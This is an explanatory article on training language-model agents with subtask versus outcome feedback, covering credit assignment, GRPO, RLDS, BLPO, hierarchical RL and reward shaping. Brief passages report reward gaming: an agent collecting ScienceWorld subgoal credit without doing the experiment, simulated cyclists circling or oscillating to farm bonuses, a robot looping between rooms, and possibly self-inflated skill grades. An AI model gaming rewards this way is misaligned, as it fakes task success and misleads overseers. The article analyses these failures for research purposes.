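# Subtask feedback and holistic judgment: can AI systems trained on the parts of a task learn to judge the whole?

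## What do subtask feedback, outcome feedback and holistic judgment mean?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts at a task and making high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and increasingly to agents, which are language models that search the web, run code and call other software over many turns before submitting a result. In such work, developers can score the finished product, separate parts of it, or both. Outcome feedback is a score for the finished product alone, while subtask feedback is a score for a bounded part, such as a reasoning step, a skill or a delegated piece of work. Holistic judgment is the ability to weigh the parts against each other, notice requirements that nobody wrote down, revise the plan, and decide whether the whole serves its purpose. Whether subtask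 feedback can produce that ability is an open question, made harder to answer because researchers use the same words for different arrangements.

### Training by reward

Researchers call the model in training a policy, meaning a rule that picks what comes next. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), the policy takes a problem and the steps so far and produces the next step. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), the policy produces one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word.

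A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. On a maths problem, it is a single stretch of text that ends in an answer. In an agent's rollout, the model's actions alternate with what the environment returns, such as search results or an error message (*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, 2026). Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) cites a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per rollout.

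The reward is the number that an attempt earns. It is hard to interpret alone, since 0.6 may be excellent on one task and poor on another. Training therefore subtracts a baseline to get the advantage, A = R − b, where R is the reward and b is commonly the average reward for that task. Suppose an agent attempts one task four times and scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The average is 0.4, so the advantages are −0.2, 0, 0 and +0.2. The update makes the choices in the last attempt more likely and those in the first less likely, while the middle two attempts don't make any choice more or less likely. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method, compares attempts in this way and gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. A single action can also have an advantage, which *Uncalibrated Reasoning* defines as the expected gain from taking that action next, compared with an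 action drawn from the current policy. For example, one search query could have its own advantage, if someone could estimate it.

In classical reinforcement learning, rewards often arrive step by step. With language models, the usual reward is a single number for the full response, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). So outcome feedback is roughly the default, and subtask feedback is something developers add.

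### A market report

A maker of electric cargo bikes might ask an AI agent to research the Portuguese market and recommend whether to start selling there next year. The agent looks up sales figures, rivals' prices and import rules. It estimates how many bikes the company could sell and at what margin, drafts a report, and recommends entering, waiting or staying out.

Feedback on the searches would cover whether each query found current, authoritative sources and whether the agent tried again when it didn't. For the calculations, a grader would check the arithmetic and the starting figure, which should be something like the number of households that might plausibly buy a cargo bike rather than the whole population. For the draft, the grader would check that each cited source supports its claim and that every question in the brief is answered. A grader could do all of this competently without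 forming any view about Portugal.

Feedback on the recommendation could come from an experienced manager who reads the report and grades the advice, or from the company acting on the advice and measuring the financial result two years later. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, call the manager's kind of grade human prejudgement, because she gives it before seeing what the advice leads to. They contrast it with grounded rewards, which come from the environment, such as sales, exam results and error rates. Both are outcome feedback, but they have different defects. The manager can reward only advice she recognises as good. The financial result arrives late and also depends on exchange rates and luck, and if the agent recommended staying out, the company has no result to measure.

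Grading the result can also reward bad work. If one mistake doubles the agent's estimate of the market's size and another halves its estimate of the margin, its recommendation may still be right and earn full reward. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which compared the two kinds of feedback on mathematics, says the main weakness of checking final answers is that some solutions reach the correct answer by incorrect reasoning. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) lists the ability to catch such cases as one advantage of process supervision, the usual name for step feedback in the literature.

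### Three ways of cutting a task

To grade the parts of a task, a trainer first has to decide what the parts are. The most familiar way is to divide the task into steps in time and grade the first search, then the second, then the estimate. The trainer can make these divisions as fine or as coarse as they like. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines a form of supervision in which the learner gets a correctness label every k steps. When k = 1, nearly every step has a label, and when k equals the length of the task, only the outcome has one. A label every ten turns on the market report would fall somewhere between.

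A task can also be divided by skill. In *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, a paper from the freelancing company Upwork, Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026) list five skills for an agent that writes long research reports: planning searches, selecting sources, revising searches, tying claims to citations, and synthesis. This list is close to the bike company's assignment. They object to scoring by step because two unrelated failures, such as a badly formed search and a false premise, can occur in the same step, and a single score merges them. In practice, though, the skills end up resembling steps. Terzolo and colleagues recommend choosing skills that match stages of the work, because with a list like "reasoning", "tool use" and "self-correction" the grader tends to place the decisive moment of every skill on the same turn. They also needed several tries per task to produce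 the lists, and two of the paper's appendices give different sets of five skills for the research task, so there is evidently more than one reasonable way to divide up a report.

The remaining way to divide a task is to delegate pieces of it. A lead agent gives the pricing question to a second agent and the import rules to a third, each returns a memo, and each memo gets a grade. Zhang treats the division of credit among collaborating agents as a separate level. There is little research on it, and only 4 of the 56 core methods in the survey are multi-agent. Delegation can also limit what an agent knows about the task. An agent graded on its steps or skills can see the whole assignment, but one that is only pricing rival bikes may not know that the client is short of cash.

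### Where the number comes from

The term "subtask feedback" causes a good deal of confusion because it can refer both to how finely a trainer divides a reward and to how the size of each share is determined. In the market report, for example, a checker might give the sales estimate 0.9 because the sums in the spreadsheet are right. Alternatively, the trainer might start from the grade for the final recommendation, say 0.4, and work out how much of that is due to the estimate. Both methods give the estimate its own score, but only the second score depends on how good the recommendation is.

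Terzolo and colleagues start with the reward for the result and divide it among skills. In their example, two attempts at a simulated science task both earn 0.4. In one, the agent never collects the items it needs for the experiment; in the other, it collects them but misreads the result. A single reward doesn't distinguish between these attempts, so the model also grades its own rollout from 1 to 5 on each skill, and the reward is split according to the grades. Suppose the same method is used for the market report, and a rollout that earns 0.4 gets 5 for searching, 2 for calculation and 4 for drafting. The method subtracts one from each grade, since a 1 means failure, which leaves 4, 1 and 3. The shares are then 0.20, 0.05 and 0.15, which add up to 0.4. The model can't raise the total by giving itself higher grades. If the recommendation earns zero, every skill gets zero, even if the spreadsheet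 was good.

The older experiment by Uesato and colleagues separates the two matters even more clearly. They trained two reward models (models that score another model's work) on school maths problems. Both produced a score after every step, so the work was divided equally finely. One learned from labels that recorded only whether the final answer was right, so it estimated the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. The other learned from human annotators who marked the first major mistake, so it estimated the chance that the steps so far were correct. The annotators still had to look ahead, because their instructions also counted a step as a major mistake if nobody could reach the correct solution without undoing it.

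Zhang describes process reward models, which score each step, as a way of splitting the final reward among the steps. That description fits a model that learned from final answers better than it fits the annotators' model, whose scores need not add up to the final reward or depend on it. This matters for judgment because a share of the final reward carries at least some information about how the whole turned out, while a local grade may carry none.

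### Four abilities

"Judgment" is a vague word, and it becomes easier to test as four abilities that show in what an agent does.

The agent has to weigh the parts. Suppose it finds strong demand, a thin margin, and a certification process that takes fourteen months. For a company that wants to sell next year, the certification time is decisive, and a report that gives it only one of twelve paragraphs has failed even if every paragraph is accurate. In the training by Terzolo and colleagues, people did part of this weighing beforehand by setting fixed weights. Revising searches counts for 0.30 of the research task, and tying claims to citations counts for 0.15. The paper lists the fixed weights as a limitation and suggests letting them adapt.

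It also has to notice requirements that nobody stated. The brief does not mention repairs, but cargo bikes break down, and a company without a mechanic in Portugal needs to be warned about this.

The agent may also need to revise the decomposition. Halfway through, it may learn that most buyers are city governments that purchase by tender, which would make the planned comparison of shop prices irrelevant. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay from Ought, an organisation that was building an AI research assistant, sketches a procedure for reviewing medical studies that includes relaxing the question and searching again if no study survives the screening. This is a kind of revision, but a person foresaw the need for it and wrote it into the plan. Revision is harder when the plan doesn't cover the situation. It may also look bad while it is happening. Silver and Sutton point out that a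 step can be harmful in the short term and still contribute to long-term success, and throwing away a finished section on shop prices would be an example.

Finally, the agent must decide when to stop, or whether to abandon the work. Terzolo and colleagues briefly mention knowing when to stop in the description of one skill for a question-answering task, where it means ending a search. An agent with judgment would sometimes also have to tell the bike company that the available data cannot support any recommendation.

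None of these is the same as task success. If the list of subtasks happens to fit the problem, an agent can work through it and give the right advice without exercising any of the four. An agent can also give sensible advice about a launch that still fails. A higher score is evidence of judgment mainly on tasks where following the list would not have been enough.

### Owning an outcome

Managers often say that people learn judgment by owning an outcome. A system in training can own an outcome in a modest sense, without pride or duty, if its choices affect the result and the result affects its update. Either condition can fail. An agent that carries out a fixed ten-step plan and earns reward for the resulting recommendation is updated on the result, but it didn't choose the plan. If an agent plans the whole project freely and earns reward only for the format of its citations, the project's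 result doesn't affect its update.

A forum essay, *reinforcement learning agency and taste*, argues that what an agent learns depends mostly on what it gets to choose, because training shapes whatever the agent was causally responsible for in the attempts that earned reward. A child who picks her own science project, from the question to the experiment, learns what is worth investigating next, while a child who is given a ready-made project learns to execute. The essay draws support from studies of animals and classrooms. In one, a kitten that walked around a chamber developed normal coordination, but a kitten that rode through the same scenes did not. The analogy to AI is only suggestive, since the essay reports no experiment that trains one model to choose its projects and another only to carry them out.

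One simple expectation is that an agent with good grades for searching, calculating, drafting and planning will also be good at judging the report. Ought comes closest to this view. It hopes to reduce long tasks to short ones that are meaningful on their own, and it remarks that decomposition is just another subtask. The other expectation is that an agent can learn judgment only from results, because the right weights and the missing requirements become visible only in how things turn out. Silver and Sutton lean this way when they argue that an agent whose actions human raters prejudge cannot discover strategies that the raters underappreciate.

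Neither source holds the unqualified version of its view. Ought expects most systems to fall between the two kinds of supervision, and Silver and Sutton would let users' satisfaction adjust the reward. Methods such as *TRACE* (2026) already add feedback on single turns to training on outcomes. The unqualified versions are still useful because evidence could contradict them. If an agent earned top marks on every part but sent the bike company into Portugal without a mechanic, that would count against the idea that good parts make a good whole. An agent that dropped a bad plan unprompted, without ever having been graded on a recommendation, would count against the idea that agents can learn to do this only from results.

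## How does credit for an outcome reach the work that produced it?

When the manager at the cargo-bike company gives the market report 0.4, the agent has already made dozens of choices, and the training method has to use that one number to adjust how likely the agent is to make each choice again. Researchers call this credit assignment, which means working out which actions deserve praise or blame for a result. It limits what an agent can learn from being responsible for an outcome, because a bad grade can't correct the decision to ignore repairs unless some of the blame is assigned to that decision. Credit assignment also only divides a grade that already exists, so if the manager doesn't care that nobody in Portugal can fix the bikes, no way of dividing her grade will teach the agent to check.

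### One grade for every token

In GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training language models to do mathematics, the advantage of token t in attempt i, out of a group of G attempts, is

A(i,t) = (r(i) − mean of the G rewards) / (standard deviation of the G rewards)

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on t, which is why every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. The earlier example, with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, left out the division by the standard deviation. That is about 0.14, so the advantages become −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. (Rewards of 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41 would give exactly the same advantages, because the division removes the size of the differences.)

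So if the attempt that scored 0.6 included a pointless search, the update makes that search more likely, along with the careful sales estimate that earned the grade. The update also makes an excellent search less likely if it was part of the attempt that scored 0.2.

A pointless search is rewarded when it appears in a good report and penalized when it appears in a bad one, so over many attempts these errors roughly cancel. The credit is about right on average, but it is noisy, and more so for longer tasks. Suppose a task has H decisions, each adding an independent amount to the final reward with the same variance. The reward's variance is then H times that of one decision's contribution, so the correlation between that contribution and the reward is 1/√H, which is 0.5 for 4 decisions and 0.125 for 64. The number of attempts needed to detect one decision's effect grows roughly in proportion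 to H, so the 64-decision task needs about sixteen times as many as the 4-decision task. Real decisions are neither independent nor equally important, so this is only a rough guide.

*VeriGate* (2026) points out that if every attempt in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With all-or-nothing rewards, this can happen often on long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and earns a reward only if every step is right. On a ten-step task, it succeeds about 60% of the time, and fewer than 2% of groups of eight attempts have identical rewards. On a 64-step task, it succeeds less than 4% of the time, and all eight attempts fail in about 74% of groups.

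Making more attempts at each task helps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers often run GRPO with far more attempts per task than older methods, because it calculates each attempt's advantage entirely by comparing it with the others. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, which was feasible because it capped each one at 1,024 tokens. A software agent that uses 131,000 tokens per attempt would need more than eight million tokens for 64 attempts at one task.

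### Grading a step by its effect on the expected result

The classical remedy is to ask how much each step changed the expected result. A value function, V(s), gives the average final reward that an agent can expect from situation s if it carries on with its current policy. A Q-function, Q(s,a), gives the average if it takes action a first and then carries on. The advantage of the action is the difference:

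A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Suppose the agent finds out halfway through that city governments buy most cargo bikes by tender. It can switch to studying tenders or continue comparing shop prices. Continuing reliably earns 0.6. Switching could earn 1.0, but the agent handles tenders so badly that it averages 0.1. It currently chooses each option half the time, so the value of its position is 0.35. Switching therefore has an advantage of −0.25, and continuing has an advantage of +0.25.

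The better plan gets the worse grade because a value function measures prospects given the agent's present abilities. If the agent handles the tenders well after the switch, that later work has an advantage of 1.0 − 0.1 = +0.9, and the two steps together come to +0.65. Continuing with shop prices yields +0.25 and then nothing more, so the totals rank the plans correctly. In general, if actions have predictable effects and the only reward comes at the end, the advantages in an attempt add up to the final reward minus the reward the agent could expect at the start.

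The effect of these grades depends on how the trainer uses them. If each step gets only its own advantage, as is usual, training at first discourages the switch. Training also improves how the agent handles tenders when it switches, and once its average result with them rises above 0.6, switching earns a better grade than not switching. But the agent may have stopped trying it by then. Changing a plan is one of the four abilities that make up holistic judgment, and in this case accurate step grades could delay learning it.

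In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Zeyu Jia, Alexander Rakhlin and Tengyang Xie prove a general version of the point about totals. If a trainer rewards each step using the advantage function of any policy, even a weak one, the policy that earns the highest total reward is also the best policy on the original task. This isn't true of Q-functions. In the tender example, the Q-values for switching and then doing well add up to 1.1 (0.1 + 1.0), while those for continuing add up to 1.2 (0.6 + 0.6). Training on Q-values would favour continuing, the worse plan, because its total counts the same safe prospect twice. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie construct a task on which this mistake loses at least a third of the maximum reward, and they call the widespread practice of using approximate Q-functions as reward models theoretically incorrect.

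Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO, generally estimates an advantage for every token, as the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes. For these estimates, developers usually train a second model, called a critic, to predict the final reward from an unfinished attempt. GRPO has no critic, which saves memory but gives up the step-by-step estimates. Developers can also estimate advantages by going back to each point in an attempt, letting the agent finish several times from there, and averaging the results. With eight continuations from each turn, grading a 64-turn attempt takes 512 partial attempts.

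When the correct answer is known, credit can be assigned with less computation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measure the probability the model assigns to the reference answer after each reasoning step. A step earns a reward only if it raises that probability above its previous peak. If the log-probability starts at −2.0 and then moves to −1.5, −1.8, −1.5 and −1.0, the four steps earn 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5. Without the peak rule, the model could earn rewards by lowering the probability and then raising it again. Training with this reward and some additional imitation of the model's own correct solutions beat GRPO on all eight datasets. The gains were 2.2 to 11 percentage points on the four text-only datasets, though each comparison used a single run.

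However, this method's update adds up the step rewards and gives the total to every reasoning token, so the step scores help more with ranking whole attempts than with identifying the good steps within an attempt. Another problem is that a market report has no reference answer. The closest substitute, a recommendation that an expert wrote in advance, would bring back the problem of rewarding only advice that the expert recognised as good.

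### Whether totals contain enough information

The main theorem of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie addresses whether, practical difficulties aside, a single number at the end contains enough information to teach an agent which steps were good. They consider a fixed collection of finished attempts, each with H steps, produced by some old policy. Every step has a true reward that depends only on the current state and the action. With process supervision the learner receives the reward for each step, and with outcome supervision it receives only the sum.

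The learner fits a rule that assigns a reward to every combination of state and action, so that the rewards add up as closely as possible to the recorded totals. It then uses the rule to fill in the missing step rewards and passes the completed data to any algorithm that needs rewards for each step.

A rule could match every total and still be wrong about the steps, because its errors can cancel. For example, it could overrate the searches by 0.3 and underrate the calculations by 0.3. The proof rules out most such errors using states that many attempts pass through. Suppose a hundred attempts reach the same state by different routes and then continue in different ways. What happens after that state doesn't depend on how an attempt got there, so if the rule's error before it varied from route to route, many of the totals would be wrong. The error up to that point must therefore be nearly the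 same for all routes. A constant error that later steps cancel does no harm, because a new policy passing through the same states gets the same cancellation.

This argument needs the old attempts to have visited the states and actions that the new policy will favour. The theorem measures that coverage with a number C, the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some state and how often the old policy did. With n recorded attempts, the error in estimating a policy's expected reward is, up to a constant factor, at most

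H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

where |R| is the number of reward rules under consideration and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

C compares single steps, not whole attempts. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options at each. The old policy chose at random, and the new one always picks the better option. If the state records only which step the agent has reached, C is 2, because the new policy picks the better option twice as often as the old one. For whole attempts, the ratio is 2 to the power of 20, about a million. Researchers had expected outcome supervision to depend on the larger number. Because outcome supervision depends on C, as process supervision does, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that if process supervision works better in experiments, the cause is probably a weakness in current algorithms and not a lack of information in outcomes.

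"No harder" holds only "up to polynomial factors in the horizon", and those factors can be large. To keep the error in the formula fixed, n has to grow with the cube of H, so doubling the length of a task means eight times as many attempts. This is an upper bound, and fewer attempts may be enough. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie leave removing such factors to later work. The theorem also covers only the number of attempts, not the expense of running an agent for hours or paying a manager to read its report, nor the computation needed to find the best-fitting reward rule.

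Language models raise a more serious problem. If every token is an action, the state is all the text so far, so two attempts that differ in one early word never share a state again. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge, in discussing a method for training on preferences, that coverage of single steps then essentially becomes coverage of whole attempts, so the earlier figure of a million applies again. A developer could make states recur by replacing the full text with a summary, such as "has sales figures, hasn't checked regulations". But the reward for each step would then have to depend on that summary alone, and it won't if the recommendation depends on a detail the summary leaves out.

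The theorem also assumes that the data was collected beforehand, whereas reinforcement learning usually generates new attempts during training. For that case, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides an algorithm that learns from outcomes alone. But the equivalence isn't universal, because the paper also identifies what it calls a fundamental separation between the two kinds of feedback, using a problem that existing algorithms solve efficiently when given step rewards.

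The theorem also applies to subtask feedback only when the step rewards are true components of the result. If a checker gives the spreadsheet 0.9 because the sums are right, that grade is not such a component, and a developer can't use the theorem to determine whether it is better or worse feedback than the outcome.

### Splitting the result among skills

Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks (RLDS), a method from Terzolo and colleagues, divides the reward for a result among skills according to the model's own grades. At each training step, the model makes six attempts at a task. It grades each skill in an attempt and names the turn that decided how that skill went. In a successful attempt, this is the earliest turn on which success depended, and in a failed one, it is the turn where the skill first went wrong. The model also retries up to three of its worst attempts, starting from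 the turn where it judges that a different action would have helped, and these retries are added to the original six attempts.

If an attempt earns a total reward of R, the share of skill k, with grade g(k), is

r(k) = R × (g(k) − 1) / Σ(g − 1)

where the sum runs over all the skills. If every grade is 1, the shares are equal. For each skill, the method subtracts the average share in the group, and the remainder is the attempt's advantage on that skill.

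The two science attempts that both earned 0.4, one with missing items and one with a misread result, show why this might help. Suppose the group contains only these two attempts, and the model grades the one with missing items 2 for gathering and 4 for interpreting, and the one with the misread result 4 for gathering and 2 for interpreting.

| Attempt | Skill | Grade | Share of 0.4 | Group average | Skill advantage |
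|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed items | Gathering | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Missed items | Interpreting | 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| Misread result | Gathering | 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| Misread result | Interpreting | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

GRPO would get no training signal from this pair, since both advantages are zero. In a larger group, it would reinforce every step of both attempts if the group's average was below 0.4 and penalize every step if the average was above 0.4. RLDS can reinforce the gathering in one attempt and the interpretation in the other.

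The method has to assign credit to the right tokens. It multiplies each skill's advantage by the skill's fixed weight (the weights add up to one) and spreads the result over the attempt in a bell curve centred on the decisive turn, with a standard deviation of one turn. The curve averages one over the attempt, so it moves credit around without adding any. In a 30-turn attempt with turns of equal length, the decisive turn gets about twelve times the average credit, and a turn three places away gets about an eighth of the average. If the model identifies the wrong turn, nearly all the credit goes to the wrong place. The method therefore requires some of the judgment one might hope to train, because an agent that doesn't recognise certification as the decisive issue will not put the credit there.

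A little algebra shows how much work the placement does. If all K skills have equal weight, the weighted sum of an attempt's skill advantages is

(1/K) × Σ(r(k) − average r(k)) = (1/K) × (R − average R)

because the shares always add up to R. This is GRPO's advantage before the division by the standard deviation, multiplied by a constant. With equal weights, then, splitting the reward doesn't change the balance of praise and blame between attempts, apart from scaling, and only the placement of credit in time is new. If the decisive turns for gathering and interpreting coincide, the +0.1 and −0.1 cancel and the attempt gets nothing.

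Unequal weights change the balance, and all four of the paper's tasks use them. With a weight of 0.6 for gathering and 0.4 for interpreting, the attempt that missed items comes out at −0.02 and the one that misread the result at +0.02, although the environment scored them equally. Unequal weights also weaken the safeguard against a model that grades itself generously. The shares still add up to the same total, but the weighted sum rises when the model gives a better grade to a heavily weighted skill. Since the training doesn't directly reward the model for high grades, biased diagnosis is a more likely problem than deliberate inflation.

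An attempt that earns zero has no credit to divide, so if it contains nine excellent turns and one fatal mistake, the nine get no credit. If other attempts in the group succeeded, the average shares are positive, so the failed attempt's advantage is negative on every skill that earned credit in those attempts. Concentrating the blame near the decisive turns can protect the good turns from it, but can't give them positive credit.

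Terzolo and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. In FrozenLake, the agent must cross a grid without stepping into a hole. In HotpotQA, it answers questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. In ScienceWorld, it does school science experiments in a text simulation, and in DeepResearch, it writes long reports based on searches and papers. The gains below are relative to plain GRPO.

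| Task | Turn limit | Relative gain in reward | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 30 | 26.7% ± 4.8% | 0.89 times GRPO's |
| FrozenLake | 10 | 11.7% ± 3.8% | 2.4 times |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 1.9% ± 5.1% | 2.3 times |
| DeepResearch | 10 | 0.7% ± 1.7% | 1.6 times |

Scores rose by 11.5 points on ScienceWorld (95% interval 9.8 to 13.3) and 9.8 points on FrozenLake (7.0 to 12.8). On HotpotQA and DeepResearch the differences are within the noise. Terzolo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how separable the skills were in each task. In ScienceWorld the decisive turns ranged from about turn 2, for breaking down the goal, to about turn 13, and attempts often did well on one skill and badly on another. In DeepResearch the decisive turns all fell within the first four or so. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited because there are only four tasks,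 and they also differ in their rewards and tools.

FrozenLake doesn't quite fit the paper's explanation. Its reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so failed attempts have no reward to divide, and the grades within them have no effect. The gain there must come from something else, such as the placement of blame, the division of credit within successful attempts, or the retries. The retries are a plausible source because RLDS also trains the model to imitate the successful ones, and the headline figures compare the full method with plain GRPO.

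ScienceWorld's reward also depends on more than the final outcome. The simulator gives partial credit for subgoals, and the developers had to cut the reward by three quarters when an agent collected this credit without performing the experiment.

Another reason for caution is that the experiments used only one small model, with 4 billion parameters. The intervals also don't cover variation between training runs with different random seeds, because they come from resampling the test questions for a fixed version of the model. The paper reports the best score from each run and compares methods after equal numbers of training steps rather than equal amounts of computing. On FrozenLake, GRPO could have taken more than twice as many steps in the same time.

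All four results measure task success, which is only indirect evidence of judgment. The method made no measurable difference on DeepResearch, the task most like the market report. DeepResearch requires an agent to decide what to look for, which sources to trust and what to conclude.

### Borrowing credit from similar stages

As noted earlier, no two attempts by a language model share a state, so there is little to compare. *BLPO* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with rules that map different situations to the same state. Its agents work in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. For each environment, the rules reduce the history of an attempt to a stage of progress, such as "the target object is still to be found", and each action to its function, such as "acquire an object that isn't yet in place". Picking up a remote control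 in one chore and a roll of toilet paper in another then count as the same move at the same stage.

Beyond-Local Policy Optimization adds up three kinds of credit. Every action in an attempt gets the usual GRPO advantage. Actions taken from an identical observation in the same task also get credit according to which of them led to better results. Finally, each action gets credit from a running record of how well its function has worked at that stage across all tasks, including those from earlier updates. Before recording a result, the method subtracts the average for that situation, so that actions don't look good just because their tasks were easy. An entry's weight halves every eight updates, and comparisons with little support count for less.

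This makes it possible to recognise good work inside a failure. In one WebShop attempt, the agent chose the right size of blanket but failed the task. The comparison within the task gave that choice negative credit, but the shared record contained many other cases in which choosing a requested shirt size or shoe colour had helped, and these turned the credit positive. RLDS would have no reward to share out after a total failure. The agent is still penalised for the failed attempt as a whole, so training may still discourage the correct choice overall, but less strongly than it discourages the mistakes.

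A 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 56.8% of WebShop tasks when trained with GRPO and 74.0% when trained with BLPO. Most of that improvement doesn't depend on the shared record. GiGPO, an earlier method that compares actions from matching observations, reached 66.5%, and HGPO, which also takes the preceding history into account, reached 71.5%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, BLPO reached 79.4% and HGPO 78.5%, a difference smaller than the variation between evaluations. Chen and colleagues took the baseline figures from the HGPO paper. Their own figures come from three evaluations of the final model, so these also leave out variation between training runs.

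The best evidence for sharing across tasks is that WebShop success with the smaller model fell from 74.0% to 67.0% when the record could draw only on earlier attempts at the same task. That was slightly worse than the 68.5% it reached with no record, presumably because estimates from so few cases added more noise than information. Sharing also takes little computing time, since calculating all the advantages took 0.61% of the time for each ALFWorld update.

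The drawback is that people have to say in advance which stages are alike. In WebShop that is fairly easy, because the request lists the product, the options and the price limit, and the rules can check each one. Even so, Chen and colleagues exclude open-ended search queries and any stage the rules can't classify from the shared record, so those choices get credit only from their own task. In the cargo-bike report, deciding to look into repairs or to drop the shop-price comparison would probably be excluded too, since nobody could write a rule for a stage they hadn't foreseen.

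## When does doing each part best fail to give the best whole?

The methods described so far start from the grade for the result and pass credit back to the parts. A trainer can instead give each part its own goal and train the agent to do each part as well as possible. Researchers in hierarchical reinforcement learning, where a programmer divides a task into subtasks and an agent learns a policy for each, have long known that this may not produce the best performance on the whole task.

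*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) distinguishes two kinds of optimal policy. A policy is recursively optimal if it does every subtask as well as possible by that subtask's own measure, given how the agent does any smaller subtasks inside it. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest total reward of any policy that the programmer's division of the task allows. Even a hierarchically optimal policy can fall short of the best possible policy, because the division may rule that policy out.

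### Two doors

Suppose a robot has to leave a room and reach a goal outside, and each step costs 1. The room has two doors.

| Door | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 7 |

If the trainer grades the robot on how quickly it leaves the room, the robot learns to use door A. It then takes the shortest route from door A to the goal and gets full marks for that too. Its policy is recursively optimal and takes 11 steps, while the hierarchically optimal policy takes 7. More practice at either subtask won't shorten the trip, since the robot already does both perfectly.

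Dietterich uses a maze of this kind, and his remedy is to add the distance remaining after each door to the exit subtask's total. Door A then totals 3 + 8 = 11 and door B totals 5 + 2 = 7, so B becomes the better local choice. The added distance is the negative of the value of standing at each door, so someone has to know or estimate that value. Dietterich describes an earlier algorithm by Dean and Lin that guesses the values, solves the subtasks, corrects the guesses and repeats. It reaches the hierarchically optimal policy, but it may take as long as learning the whole task undivided. In his own experiments, Dietterich gave every acceptable ending of a subtask the same value.

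The local choice saved 2 steps inside the room but added 6 outside it, for a net loss of 4. In a case like this, the loss can't exceed the difference between the number of steps remaining after each exit. If the room had only one door, or if both doors were equally far from the goal, grading the exit on speed would do no harm. Dietterich thinks earlier researchers overlooked the problem because their subtasks had only one possible end state.

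A badly defined subtask can do more damage. Suppose the robot can also walk back into the first room, and the programmer defines the second room's subtask as finished when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most positions, the shortest way to finish is to go back through a door. The robot then moves back and forth between the rooms forever, completing a subtask each time it leaves one.

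Programmers accept these risks because a subtask that ignores its context is easier to learn and reuse. For example, one policy for leaving the room serves every destination. In three test domains, Dietterich's method learned much faster than an ordinary learner that treated the task as a whole, as long as each subtask could ignore irrelevant details. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) notes that a designer can make relevant facts, such as the destination, part of selected subtasks. The grade must also depend on those facts, because a robot that knows the destination but is rewarded for speed will still pick door A.

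### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

A trainer who wants to encourage progress may prefer to keep the reward for the whole task and add smaller rewards along the way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The trainer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every situation s. It can be thought of as a progress score. When action a takes the agent from s to s′, the agent earns the extra reward

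F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The theorem says that every policy that is optimal with the extra rewards is also optimal without them, and vice versa, whatever potential the trainer chooses.

The reason is easiest to see when γ = 1. The extra rewards over an attempt are Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and so on, so every potential except the first and last cancels in the sum. The theorem requires the final situation to have zero potential here, which leaves −Φ(s₀). All attempts start from s₀, so their totals shift by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

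In the two-door example, the trainer might assign a potential of 4 to every position outside the room and 0 to the room and the goal. The robot then earns 4 at either door and loses 4 when it reaches the goal, so the totals are still −11 for door A and −7 for door B.

An arbitrary bonus doesn't have this property. If the robot gets 5 points for leaving the room within four steps and keeps them, door A comes to −6 and door B stays at −7. The slower route is now the best policy by total reward, so even an agent that looks ahead to the end of the task will learn it. Ng and colleagues proved that, apart from rescaling all the rewards, any other kind of addition can make a worse policy optimal unless the trainer knows something more about the task.

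In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle on a line of positions leading to a goal worth 100 points. Each move loses 1 point, and the trainer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward then earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 point per round trip and can earn more by riding back and forth indefinitely than by finishing. With a potential, it would also lose the 3 points on the way back, so a round trip would lose 2 points, as it did before the trainer added the bonus. Klassen also quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, and found that it circled the starting point.

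Giving each bonus only once prevents this sort of farming, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which path the agent prefers, as the 5 points for a quick exit did.

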